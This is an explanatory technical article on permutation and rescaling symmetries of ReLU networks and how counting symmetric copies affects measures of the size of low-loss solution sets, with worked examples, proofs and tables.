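# Permutation and rescaling symmetries and the size of neural network solution sets

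## Why one function has many weight vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of clothing. The function it computes depends on its architecture (how many units it has and how they connect), the weights on its connections, and its biases, which are constants, one per unit. The weights and biases, listed in a fixed order, form the network's weight vector. Training changes the weight vector but not the architecture.

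Many weight vectors give exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attribute a significant portion of this duplication to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Fully connected networks with ReLU activation have two kinds of symmetry. One is swapping hidden units, and the other is multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Anyone measuring the size of the set of good solutions has to decide how to treat these copies.

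### Weight space, loss and the starting distribution

Weight space is the set of all weight vectors that a fixed architecture can have. For a network with D weights and biases, it is ordinary D-dimensional space, with one axis for each weight or bias. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weight vector w does on the training data, by comparing its output with the right answer for each example and averaging the results. Training usually means some form of gradient descent, which takes many small steps to lower the loss. For a chosen threshold ε, the low-loss set contains every w with L(w) ≤ ε.

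Weight space has infinite volume, so the volume of the low-loss set means little without something to compare it with. One natural comparison is the initialisation distribution, the probability distribution from which the software draws the starting weights. According to PyTorch's reference page for an ordinary layer, *Linear*, the library by default draws every weight and bias uniformly between −1/√n and +1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The probability that starting weights drawn this way fall in the low-loss set is one measure of the set's size.

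### Two hidden units, seven numbers

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight, adds its bias, and passes the result z through ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each times an outgoing weight, plus an output bias. With arbitrary numbers:

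f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x + 4) + 1

The first unit has (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight) = (2, −1, 3), and the second has (−1, 4, −2). The output bias is 1, so the full weight vector has seven entries. At x = 3, the first unit gives ReLU(5) = 5 and the second gives ReLU(1) = 1, so the output is 15 − 2 + 1 = 14.

Swapping the two units, each with its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, changes the vector to (−1, 4, −2), (2, −1, 3), 1. The new vector is about 10.9 away from the old one in weight space, but the output at x = 3 is −2 + 15 + 1 = 14, as before.

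Doubling the incoming weight and bias of the unit (2, −1, 3) and halving its outgoing weight gives (4, −2, 1.5). At x = 3, the new unit computes ReLU(10) = 10 and contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15, the same as before. The table includes three more inputs, and its last row shows an easy mistake, which is to double the incoming weight but not the bias.

| Weight vector | f(0) | f(1) | f(3) | f(5) | Length of vector |
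|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −7 | −2 | 14 | 28 | 6.00 |
| Units swapped | −7 | −2 | 14 | 28 | 6.00 |
| Swapped, then rescaled | −7 | −2 | 14 | 28 | 6.65 |
| Rescaled without the bias | −7 | −0.5 | 15.5 | 29.5 | 6.42 |

Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged because a sum is the same in any order. This holds for every activation function, provided all the units in the layer share it. Rescaling requires a property of ReLU called positive homogeneity, which means that ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every c > 0. The equation can fail when c is negative. For example, if c = −1 and z = 5, ReLU(cz) is 0 but c·ReLU(z) is −5. The smooth S-shaped activation tanh lacks this property even for positive c, since tanh(1) is 0.76 but half of tanh(2) is 0.48.

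*Permutation symmetry* means that reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. *Rescaling symmetry* means that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the function unchanged. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write both in matrix form. If a layer has incoming weight matrix W, bias vector b and outgoing matrix V, a permutation matrix P sends them to PW, Pb and VPᵀ, and a diagonal matrix D with positive entries sends them to DW, Db and VD⁻¹. The function stays the same because P and D pass through the ReLU and cancel with Pᵀ and D⁻¹.

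Permutation and rescaling each involve only two adjacent layers, so both can be applied at every hidden layer of a deep network. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) give an example with two hidden layers of two units each. They swap the units of the first layer, and separately reduce one unit's incoming weight from 2 to 1 while doubling its outgoing weights.

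### Orbits, the quotient and equivalence classes

The *orbit* of a weight vector is the set of all weight vectors that the symmetries can reach from it. In the two-unit example, the units can be ordered in two ways, and each unit has a scale factor that can take any positive value. The orbit therefore consists of two curved, two-dimensional surfaces in a seven-dimensional space. The surfaces do not touch, because the first unit's incoming weight is positive on one and negative on the other. In the notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi guessed that the shape would be many permuted copies of one continuous set, which is correct for this small network.

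The last column of the table shows that swapping units preserves the length of the weight vector, but rescaling does not. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) found that the symmetries of tanh networks also preserve length, so all the copies of an optimum lie on one sphere. With c = 100 instead of 2, rescaling gives the example's vector a length of 224. Since c has no upper limit, the rescaling orbit is unbounded.

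In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) conclude that a quantity that changes along an orbit is a property of the chosen weight vector, not of the function. Their example is a standard method for estimating a trained network's uncertainty. Its formula contains the length of the weight vector and a term for how sharply the loss curves around that vector. This term acts as a measure of volume. Rescaling the network changes the uncertainties the method reports, even though the predictions stay the same.

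The *quotient space* is the space in which each orbit counts as one point. For the two-unit architecture it has five dimensions (seven minus the two scale factors). These correspond to the positions of the two kinks in the graph of f, the change in slope at each kink, and the graph's overall height. The kinks are at x = 0.5, where the slope changes by +6, and at x = 4, where it changes by −2.

The *functional equivalence class* of a weight vector is the set of all weight vectors, in the same architecture, that compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, writes it as F[w] = {w′ : f_w′ = f_w}. The class always contains the orbit and may contain more, but in the example the two are equal. Any two-unit network with this graph must have one unit's kink at 0.5 and the other's at 4, with slope changes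 of 6 and −2. This determines each unit except for its scale and the side of the kink on which it is active. The four possible choices of side give slopes of 0, −6, 2 and −4 at the far left of the graph. The actual slope there is 2, so only one choice fits.

For a typical weight vector in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the only other weight vectors that compute the same function are those produced by permutation and rescaling. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) credits this result to earlier classifications. There are exceptions, and deeper networks have more of them. For example, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function.

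### Where the observation came from

Farrugia-Roberts traces the search for such symmetries to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Networks at the time mostly used tanh or similar activations. With these, rescaling a unit's weights changes the function, but reversing the sign of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights does not, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A single layer of H hidden units has H! orderings and 2ᴴ patterns of sign flips. Reed and Marks calculate in *Neural Smithing* (1999) that ten units give 3.7 billion weight vectors for one function.

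Hecht-Nielsen asked whether there were any other symmetries. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann showed that for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, two weight vectors compute the same function only if exchanging units and flipping signs turns one into the other. The orbit of a typical tanh network is therefore a finite set of points that can be counted. Counting is not enough for ReLU networks, because rescaling makes their orbits continuous. Pal and Rai credit the rescaling orbits to work by Neyshabur and colleagues and by Dinh and colleagues between 2015 and 2017.

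Deng and colleagues have given one answer to Hecht-Nielsen's question for ReLU networks. They proved that permutation and positive rescaling are the only quasianalytic maps of the whole weight space that preserve the network's function. Quasianalytic maps are smooth enough that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere. The theorem covers only maps that preserve the function for every weight vector, so particular weight vectors may still have other equivalents.

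Chen and colleagues concluded in 1993 that a search can visit only one copy of each tanh network by staying within a wedge or cone that fills a minute fraction of weight space. Reed and Marks saw less benefit in this, because the cones are identical, each contains every function the network can compute, and a single cone is still huge.

### Why the size of the set matters

In AI safety, the question comes up through a definition of optimization. In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system by its "tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations", the target set. The system must do this from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. The target set has to be small relative to the basin. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, but billiard balls bouncing around a table do not, because nudging one changes where they come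 to rest. Flint's first example is a computer program that finds √2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its running estimate halfway through, it still arrives at √2.

Training a neural network looks like the same thing in more dimensions, with the low-loss set as the target. (Flint's configurations are physical states of the whole computer, so using the weight vector alone is a simplification.) Whether that target is small depends on whether we describe it in weight space or function space. Suppose that every low-loss weight vector of some network computed the same function. The target would be a single point in function space, but in weight space it would be an immense number of separate pieces, each stretching to infinity. The weight-space description suggests that training can hardly miss its target, while the function-space description of the same network suggests that training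 reaches a very small one.

Shalizi reports in his notebook that Chen and colleagues, and Kůrková and Kainen a year later, thought the copies partly explained why training from different starting points produces networks that behave almost alike. They may be right, but Reed and Marks's identical cones are a reason for caution, because a run that begins in one cone can easily reach only that cone's solutions. Commenters pointed out a related weakness in Flint's definition, which is that the result depends on which configuration space one picks.

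### A network of realistic size

Seven numbers are too few to show how large these effects get. PyTorch's *Build the Neural Network* (2021), a beginners' tutorial, has a convenient network for the purpose. It sorts 28 × 28 pixel images of clothing into ten classes, and has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units each, and ten outputs. The layer sizes and the default starting range give these figures:

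| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total | Starting range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 to 512 | 401,408 | 512 | 401,920 | ±0.0357 |
| 512 to 512 | 262,144 | 512 | 262,656 | ±0.0442 |
| 512 to 10 | 5,120 | 10 | 5,130 | ±0.0442 |
| Whole network | 668,672 | 1,034 | 669,706 | |

This network's weight space has 669,706 dimensions. Each of the 1,024 hidden units has its own independent scale factor, and the two hidden layers have (512!)² joint orderings, a number with 2,334 digits. All of those orderings give distinct weight vectors only if no two units in a layer are identical, which is practically always true of random starting weights. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) states this condition.

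The two symmetries also have different effects on a weight vector's probability density under the starting distribution. Swapping two units in a layer doesn't change this density, because all the weights in a layer have the same range. Rescaling can move a weight outside its range. For example, doubling a first-layer weight of 0.03 gives 0.06, which the default initialisation cannot produce.

To find out how much of the low-loss set's size comes from copies, one has to answer several questions, and the order matters because the later ones depend on the earlier:

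1. Which measures of size change at all when permuted copies count only once?
2. What replaces counting for rescaling, where the copies form a continuum and their volume depends on the choice of measure?
3. Which weight vectors compute the same function although neither symmetry connects them?
4. How large is the set of functions itself, with weight vectors out of the picture?
5. How much size remains around an actual trained network, and how can one estimate it?
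6. Are two separately trained networks copies of each other, or different solutions?
7. In which space should the target be small before training counts as optimization in Flint's sense?

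## Which measures of size change when permuted copies are merged

People use "size" for at least five properties of a low-loss set. Merging the permuted copies, so that all reorderings of a network count as one, shrinks two of these five measures and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Measure of size | Meaning | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance that freshly drawn starting weights fall in the low-loss set | Unchanged |
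| Raw volume | The ordinary D-dimensional volume of the set | N times smaller, but so is the volume of the whole space |
| Number of separate minima | How many disconnected pieces the set has | Up to N times smaller |
| Codimension | The dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the set | Unchanged |
| Volume exponent | How fast the volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls | Unchanged |

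### What the five measures are

Probability is the easiest measure of size to interpret. In *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, Bernstein and Yue (2021) define the information content of the set of weight vectors that fit the training data without error. It is ln(1/P), where P is the probability that a randomly drawn weight vector is in the set, so it grows as solutions become rarer. If there are M equally likely weight vectors and K of them are solutions, the information content equals ln M − ln K.

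Raw volume is often infinite, even for the region around a single trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes this in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Several pixel positions play no part in the images used to test it, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without effect. Dividing an infinite volume by N leaves it infinite, so to get a usable number, one has to confine the weights to a bounded region or measure probability instead.

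The number of separate minima may be the measure that merging changes most, but the size of the change depends on the loss threshold ε. If all the units in a network are different, each minimum is one of N permuted copies, and merging divides the count by N as long as the copies are separate at that threshold. Brea and colleagues constructed paths that connect a minimum to its permuted copies. Along such a path, two units in one layer gradually take on the same incoming weights, while the rest of the network adjusts to keep the loss low. Once the two units are identical, every other reordering of that layer can be reached without raising the loss further. One can shift all the outgoing weight of one unit onto the other, so that the first no longer affects the output. It can then replace a third unit, and so on. If ε is above the highest loss on the path, all the reorderings of that layer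 lie in one connected piece, and merging them does not change the number of pieces.

The orbit of the earlier two-unit network is a pair of two-dimensional surfaces in a seven-dimensional space, so its codimension is five. Merging the permuted copies leaves a single surface of the same dimension, so the codimension is still five.

The volume exponent needs a longer definition. Let L₀ be the lowest loss the network can reach, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight vectors whose loss is within ε of L₀, with all weights confined to a bounded region. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the power λ is the volume exponent. Its usual name is the learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give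 the full form, which Sumio Watanabe discovered:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant and m is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out.

Two of their examples have only two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the exponent λ is 1. More generally, an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in D dimensions has λ = D/2. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only 1/4. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the first area by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of about 3.2, so the second loss has a much larger low-loss set when ε is small.

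If merging divides V(ε) by N, it divides the constant c by N and leaves the exponent λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse preserves the exponent, even though it can change the volume at every ε. The exponent of the whole weight space is the smallest of the local exponents around the best weight vectors. Reordered copies all have the same local exponent, so removing all but one of them cannot change this minimum. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) expresses the same law in terms of the fraction of weight space that the low-loss set fills. In that form, N cancels at every ε.

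### Why the fraction stays the same

The proof that the fraction is invariant is short and covers much more than permutations. Let μ be the initialisation distribution, so that μ(A) is the probability that the starting weights fall in a set A. Let q map each weight vector to its orbit. The *pushforward measure* of μ assigns to any set B of orbits the probability μ(q⁻¹(B)) that the starting weights lie in one of those orbits.

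Let A be the low-loss set and q(A) the set of orbits that contain at least one member of A. The claim is that the pushforward measure of q(A) equals μ(A).

1. Every weight vector in A belongs to one of the orbits in q(A), so A is contained in q⁻¹(q(A)).
2. Take any w in q⁻¹(q(A)). Its orbit contains some a in A. Since w and a compute the same function, they have the same loss, so L(w) = L(a) ≤ ε and w is in A as well.
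3. The sets A and q⁻¹(q(A)) are therefore identical, and so are their probabilities.

Like the low-loss set, weight space is a union of whole orbits, so its measure is 1 before and after merging. The low-loss set therefore makes up the same fraction of the quotient space as it does of weight space.

This proof uses only the fact that the symmetry doesn't change the loss. It doesn't require a finite number of copies, copies of equal volume, or a starting distribution that is symmetric across the copies. So the identity also holds for rescaling, where the copies form a continuum. It even holds if we merge all the weight vectors that compute the same function, whatever makes them equivalent.

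The proof requires a set made of whole orbits. A small ball B around one trained network is not such a set, because it contains that network but not its distant reorderings. Here q⁻¹(q(B)) consists of B and all its permuted copies, and has larger measure than B.

### The same result by dividing volumes

Some readers may find a second derivation for permutations easier to picture. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, point out that reordering units is a linear operation that preserves the length of the weight vector. It therefore preserves volume. They also note that the usual Gaussian distributions over weights and PyTorch's default initialisation assign the same density to every reordering of the units.

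A *slice* is a rule that picks one representative from each orbit. One such rule is to list the units of each hidden layer in order of their biases, smallest first. (Ties have probability zero.) This splits weight space into N regions, one for each ordering, and each region has probability 1/N. The low-loss set splits in the same way, because a reordering carries the part of it in one region exactly onto the part in another. Keeping only the slice therefore divides the set by N and the space by N:

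(μ(A)/N) / (1/N) = μ(A)

In a network with two parameters, merging permuted copies can halve the area of the solution set without changing the fraction of the space it fills. Let the output be ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b), with a and b drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The graph has kinks at a and b, and swapping the two parameters leaves the function unchanged. Suppose the target function has kinks at 0.2 and 0.7, and a network counts as low-loss if each kink is within 0.05 of its target. The low-loss set then consists of two squares with sides of 0.1, centred at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2). Their total area is 0.02 and the space has area 1, so solutions fill 2% of the space. If we merge the copies by keeping only the networks with a ≤ b, the space becomes a triangle of area 0.5 and the solutions become a single square of area 0.01, which is still 2% of the space.

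The information content, ln M − ln K, also stays the same if every orbit has N members. Merging then divides both M and K by N, so both logarithms fall by ln N.

### What dividing only one side costs

The usual error is to divide the solution set, but not the whole space, by the number of copies. In the example with two kinks, this compares one square of area 0.01 with a space of area 1, which gives 1% instead of 2%.

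The error is far larger in a network of realistic size. The clothing classifier from PyTorch's tutorial has two hidden layers of 512 units each, which together can be ordered in (512!)^2, or about 10^2333, ways. Dividing the size of the solution set by this number, but not the size of the whole parameter space, makes solutions look 10^2333 times rarer than they are.

On a logarithmic scale, that number is small relative to the size of the network. In bits, it is log₂((512!)²), or about 7,750. The network has 669,706 weights and biases, so the error is about 0.012 bits for each. PyTorch stores each of them as a 32-bit number by default.

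An argument that Bernstein and Yue attribute to Denker and Wittner (1988) uses the same count to limit how rare solutions can be. If each weight takes up w bits, a network with D weights has 2^(wD) possible weight vectors. If one of them fits the training data and no two of its units are identical, then all N reorderings fit too, and P is at least N/2^(wD). The denominator is not divided by N because the numerator counts every copy. For the clothing network with 32-bit weights, the information content is therefore at most 21,422,842 bits, which is 0.036% lower than the limit of 21,430,592 bits without the symmetries.

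Stirling's approximation shows what happens as networks get wider. It gives log₂(n!) ≈ n·log₂(n/e), so two hidden layers of n units contribute about 2n·log₂(n/e) bits. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, the network has n² + 796n + 10 weights and biases. Dividing one by the other gives roughly

2·log₂(n/e) / (n + 796)

bits per parameter. The numerator grows like a logarithm and the denominator in proportion to n, so the ratio eventually goes to zero. The table uses the exact factorials.

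| Units per hidden layer | Weights and biases | Bits from permutations | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55,050 | 592 | 0.0108 |
| 256 | 269,322 | 3,368 | 0.0125 |
| 512 | 669,706 | 7,750 | 0.0116 |
| 2,048 | 5,824,522 | 39,160 | 0.0067 |
| 8,192 | 73,629,706 | 189,371 | 0.0026 |

The share rises slightly at first because, in a narrow version of this network, most of the weights are on connections from the 784 pixels, and their number grows only in proportion to n. The share peaks at about 230 units per layer and then falls. Other architectures give similarly small figures. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) puts the number of permuted copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, at around 10^6000, or roughly 0.002 bits per parameter.

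Bernstein and Yue concluded from the same approximation that permutation symmetry does not seem to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. As the width grows, the number of weight vectors grows faster than the number of permutations, and their upper bound on information content goes to infinity. They left open the possibility that other symmetries, which are harder to count, might explain it better.

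For the clothing network, the volume exponent λ is at most D/2, or 334,853. If it were that high, each halving of ε would cut the volume by 334,853 bits, about 43 times what the permuted copies contribute. The true exponent may be much lower. But the copies contribute a fixed 7,750 bits (as long as they don't overlap), while the reduction in volume keeps growing as ε shrinks.

### When to multiply by the number of copies

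Multiplying by N is right when one starts with the probability P(B) of a neighbourhood B around a single trained network and wants the total for all N reordered copies of B. If none of the copies overlap, that total is N·P(B).

People who measure trained networks are usually in this position. Scherlis and Belrose, for example, start from one trained weight vector and move away from it in straight lines until the network's behaviour has changed by more than a set amount, so the region they measure excludes any copy beyond that boundary. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from the initialisation distribution would fall in this region with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or around 39 bits per parameter. Pythia's architecture differs from the clothing network's, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a correction of hundredths of a bit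 per parameter would barely change an estimate of this size.

An estimate from random draws needs no correction for permuted copies. Scherlis and Belrose describe a method called Guess & Check, which Chiang and colleagues tested in 2022. It draws random weights repeatedly until the training loss is low enough. If 20 of a million draws succeed, the low-loss set has a probability of about 0.002%. This figure already includes every permuted copy, so multiplying it by the number of copies would count them twice.

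The classic use of the factor is in Bayesian model comparison. The *evidence* for a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data, averaged over a prior distribution on its weights. If the likelihood is 1 for weight vectors that fit the data and 0 for all others, the evidence is the prior probability of the solution set, as Bernstein and Yue note. The average can rarely be computed exactly, so a common shortcut, the Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian curve to one peak of the posterior (the distribution over weights given the data) and uses the volume under it.

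Evidence computed from a single peak leaves out all of that peak's copies. In 1992 David MacKay corrected for this in networks with one hidden layer of h tanh units by multiplying the evidence from one peak by 2ʰ·h!, the number of copies that sign flips and reorderings produce. With ten hidden units, this adds 22 to the natural logarithm of the evidence. With nine units the factor is 20 times smaller, so omitting the correction when comparing the two networks would shift the odds by a factor of 20 against the wider one.

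*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) criticises the Laplace approximation for representing only one of the many peaks in a modern network's posterior. MacKay's factor accounts for copies of that peak, but some of the missing peaks belong to different functions, which no symmetry factor can account for.

The same correction applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds depend on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of trained weights has moved from a prior chosen before training. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) remarks that a bound that ignores symmetries can probably be improved. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) recalls the underlying result from earlier work, that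 applying the same map to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them.

Merging can reduce this divergence even though it leaves the fraction unchanged, because the trained distribution usually sits on one copy. Suppose the trained distribution is the prior restricted to a neighbourhood B. The divergence is then ln(1/P(B)), and merging N copies that don't overlap lowers it to ln(1/(N·P(B))). The reduction is ln N, or about 5,372 nats for the clothing network. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the trained distribution already covered all the copies equally, merging would not reduce the divergence.

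The saving could matter more for these bounds than 0.012 bits per parameter suggests, because the bounds divide the divergence by the number of training examples, not the number of weights. With 60,000 examples, a saving of 5,372 nats is about 0.09 nats per example, which is enough to make a difference when a bound is close to being useful.

### When copies overlap or coincide

Multiplying by N gives too large an answer if the copies overlap. If the correct kinks in the earlier two-kink network are at 0.48 and 0.52, the two squares overlap in a smaller square with sides of 0.06. Their combined area is 0.0164, while doubling one square gives 0.02, which is 22% too much. If both kinks belong at 0.5, the squares coincide and doubling gives twice the right answer. The identity for the whole set still holds in these cases. With the kinks at 0.48 and 0.52, the solutions fill 1.64% of both the unit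 square and the triangle.

Statisticians met this problem in mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several bell curves. Relabelling the k curves doesn't change the blend, so every fit has k! copies. Marin and Robert (2008), in *Approximating the marginal likelihood in mixture models*, used a standard dataset of the speeds of 82 galaxies. They estimated the logarithm of the evidence by sampling randomly from the posterior, then corrected the estimate by averaging over all the relabellings. This averaging gives the right symmetry whether or not the posterior's peaks are separate.

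| Number of curves | Original log evidence | Corrected log evidence | Factor between them | k! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −116.37 | −115.68 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −105.14 | −103.35 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | −104.19 | −102.66 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 5 | −103.91 | −101.93 | 7.2 | 120 |

With two or three curves, multiplying by k! is exactly the right correction. For two curves, Marin and Robert also checked the result against a brute-force simulation, which agreed to four digits. Multiplying by k! would have overstated the evidence by a factor of about 5 with four curves and about 17 with five. The peaks are less separate in those cases, so the sampler had probably already covered parts of several peaks.

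*On the use of marginal posteriors in marginal likelihood estimation via importance-sampling* (2013) reports Radford Neal's remark that multiplying by k! is valid only when the symmetric peaks are well separated. According to *Evidence estimation in finite and infinite mixture models and applications* (2022), the estimate is too small by a factor of exactly k! when the sampler visits only one peak.

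*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for neural networks that covers the cases in between. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically a single Gaussian peak, q₀. Averaging q₀ over all N reorderings gives a second distribution, q_mix. Under the paper's conditions the two fit the data equally well, but q₀ scores worse because it does not account for the symmetry. The difference in score is the KL divergence of q₀ from q_mix.

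Since q_mix is at least q₀/N everywhere, this difference is at most ln N. It equals ln N when the copies don't overlap and zero when they coincide. Raising e to the power of the difference therefore gives an effective number of copies between 1 and N. The factors 4.6 and 7.2 in the galaxy example play a similar role.

It is unclear whether multiplying by the full factor of N is safe for large networks. Gelberg and colleagues proved that equivalent peaks lie close together in wide networks with one hidden layer. Separately, they fitted one Gaussian to a pair of identical peaks, and it settled halfway between the two unless their centres were about five standard deviations apart. Both results are reasons for caution about multiplying by N in wide networks, where N is also largest. However, how much the peaks overlap depends on their breadth as well as the distance between them.

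Identical units cause a related problem, since swapping them produces no new weight vector. If k of the n units in a layer are the same, the layer has n!/k! distinct orderings instead of n!. Random starting weights practically never coincide, but weights on a coarse grid often do. Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, examined a network with one input, four hidden units and twelve parameters. If each parameter can take two values, there are 2¹² = 4,096 weight vectors. Dividing by 4! gives about 171 orbits, but the true number is 330. With three values per parameter, the estimate is closer because coincidences are rarer. Division gives about 22,143 orbits, and the true number is 27,405.

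### Counting each function once is a new measure

When permuted copies are merged, the resulting points need not all have the same weight. Giving them equal weight means choosing a new measure, which can make the measured size of the solution set larger or smaller.

Suppose an architecture has 100 equally likely weight vectors, of which 60 compute function A, 30 compute B and 10 compute C. The pushforward measure gives the three functions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If we instead count each function once, each gets a probability of one third.

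| Functions with low loss | Share of weight vectors | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% |
| B | 30% | 33% |
| C | 10% | 33% |
| A and B | 90% | 67% |
| B and C | 40% | 67% |

Moving from weight vectors to functions does not necessarily shrink the solution set. The change makes the set look smaller if A is the only solution, but more than three times larger if C is the only solution.

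The small network that Szymanski and colleagues studied shows the same effect with permutations alone. Each hidden unit has three parameters that can each take two values, so it has eight possible settings. Networks whose four hidden units are all different make up 70 of the 330 orbits. Each of these orbits has 24 members, so together they contain 41% of the weight vectors but are only 21% of the orbits. Networks whose four units are all identical make up eight orbits with one member each, which is 0.2% of the weight vectors and 2.4% of the orbits. Counting each orbit once, instead of each weight vector, therefore roughly halves the share of the first kind and multiplies the share of the second by about twelve.

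The right measure depends on the question. The pushforward measure is the right one for finding the chance that random starting weights already compute a good function, because they are six times as likely to compute A as C. It is also the right one for testing what Scherlis and Belrose call the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks generalise well because simple functions take up more of weight space. Counting every function once would erase the differences that the hypothesis relies on.

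Counting each function once makes sense when the goal is to know how many different behaviours an architecture can produce. Even counting orbits gives too high a number. The network with 4,096 weight vectors has 330 orbits, but Szymanski and colleagues found only 41 distinguishable functions among them when the units were ReLUs. With continuous weights the number of functions is normally infinite, so a count has to group together functions that are nearly the same, as a covering number does.

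## Removing rescaling

The hidden units of the clothing network have about 10^2333 orderings, and one can remove the permuted copies by dividing by that number. Rescaled copies cannot be removed by such a division, because each of the network's 1,024 scale factors can take any positive value, so every function has a continuum of copies. How much space they fill depends on how one measures it.

### Why rescaling is harder to remove than permutation

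Reordering units preserves volume, but rescaling usually changes it. A first-layer unit in the clothing network has 785 incoming weights (counting its bias) and 512 outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume of any small region of weight space by 2^785/2^512 = 2^273, or about 10^82, even though the new region contains the same functions as the old one. For a second-layer unit, which has 513 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, the factor is about 10^151. The raw volume around one trained network is therefore a poor indicator of any property of its function.

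Rescaling orbits are also unbounded, so the raw volume of a low-loss set can be infinite. The set's probability under the starting distribution is finite, but that distribution gives rescaled copies different densities. For example, if all the weights are drawn from one Gaussian, copies with a larger weight norm have a lower density. Laurent and colleagues note in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that no distribution could make all the copies equally likely, because a uniform distribution can't cover an unbounded range.

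Weight decay, a common addition to the training loss proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, also penalises the copies unequally. Merging copies leaves the low-loss fraction unchanged only if the loss is the same everywhere on an orbit, so the low-loss set must be defined by the loss on the data alone, even for a network trained with weight decay.

### Three answers for a network with two weights

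The network f(x) = abx has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b. Adding a ReLU would not change the output while a and x are positive. Suppose the correct function is f(x) = x, so a solution must have ab = 1. Let a and b each lie between 0 and 10. We count a network as low-loss if |ab − 1| ≤ 0.01.

Multiplying a by c and dividing b by c leaves the product p = ab unchanged, so each orbit is a hyperbola. The quotient is the range of possible products, from 0 to 100. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure the fraction of possibilities that are solutions.

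With a and b uniform, the pushforward measure of the solutions is the area of the low-loss band divided by 100, the area of the square. For a given a, b has to lie between 0.99/a and 1.01/a, an interval of length 0.02/a. Since b can't exceed 10, a has to be at least about 0.1. Adding up the intervals gives

0.02 × ∫ da/a from 0.1 to 10 = 0.02 × ln 100 ≈ 0.092

and dividing by 100 gives about 9.2 in 10,000.

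Another option is to treat every product between 0 and 100 as equally likely. The solutions then take up an interval of length 0.02 out of 100, or 2 in 10,000.

One can also keep a single point from each orbit, such as the one where a = b, and measure length along the slice these points form. On this slice, a² has to lie between 0.99 and 1.01, so a lies between about 0.995 and 1.005. This interval has a length of about 0.01 out of 10, or 10 in 10,000.

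The first and third answers are close only by accident. The table shows that they move apart when the target or the size of the square changes. Fractions in the table are per 10,000.

| Measure | Density at product p | Target ab = 1 | Target ab = 50 | Target ab = 1, weights up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushforward | ln(100/p)/100 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| Uniform product | 1/100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
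| Length along a = b | 1/(20√p) | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The densities are for weights up to 10. For a target of 50, treating the products as equally likely makes solutions look more common than the other two measures do.

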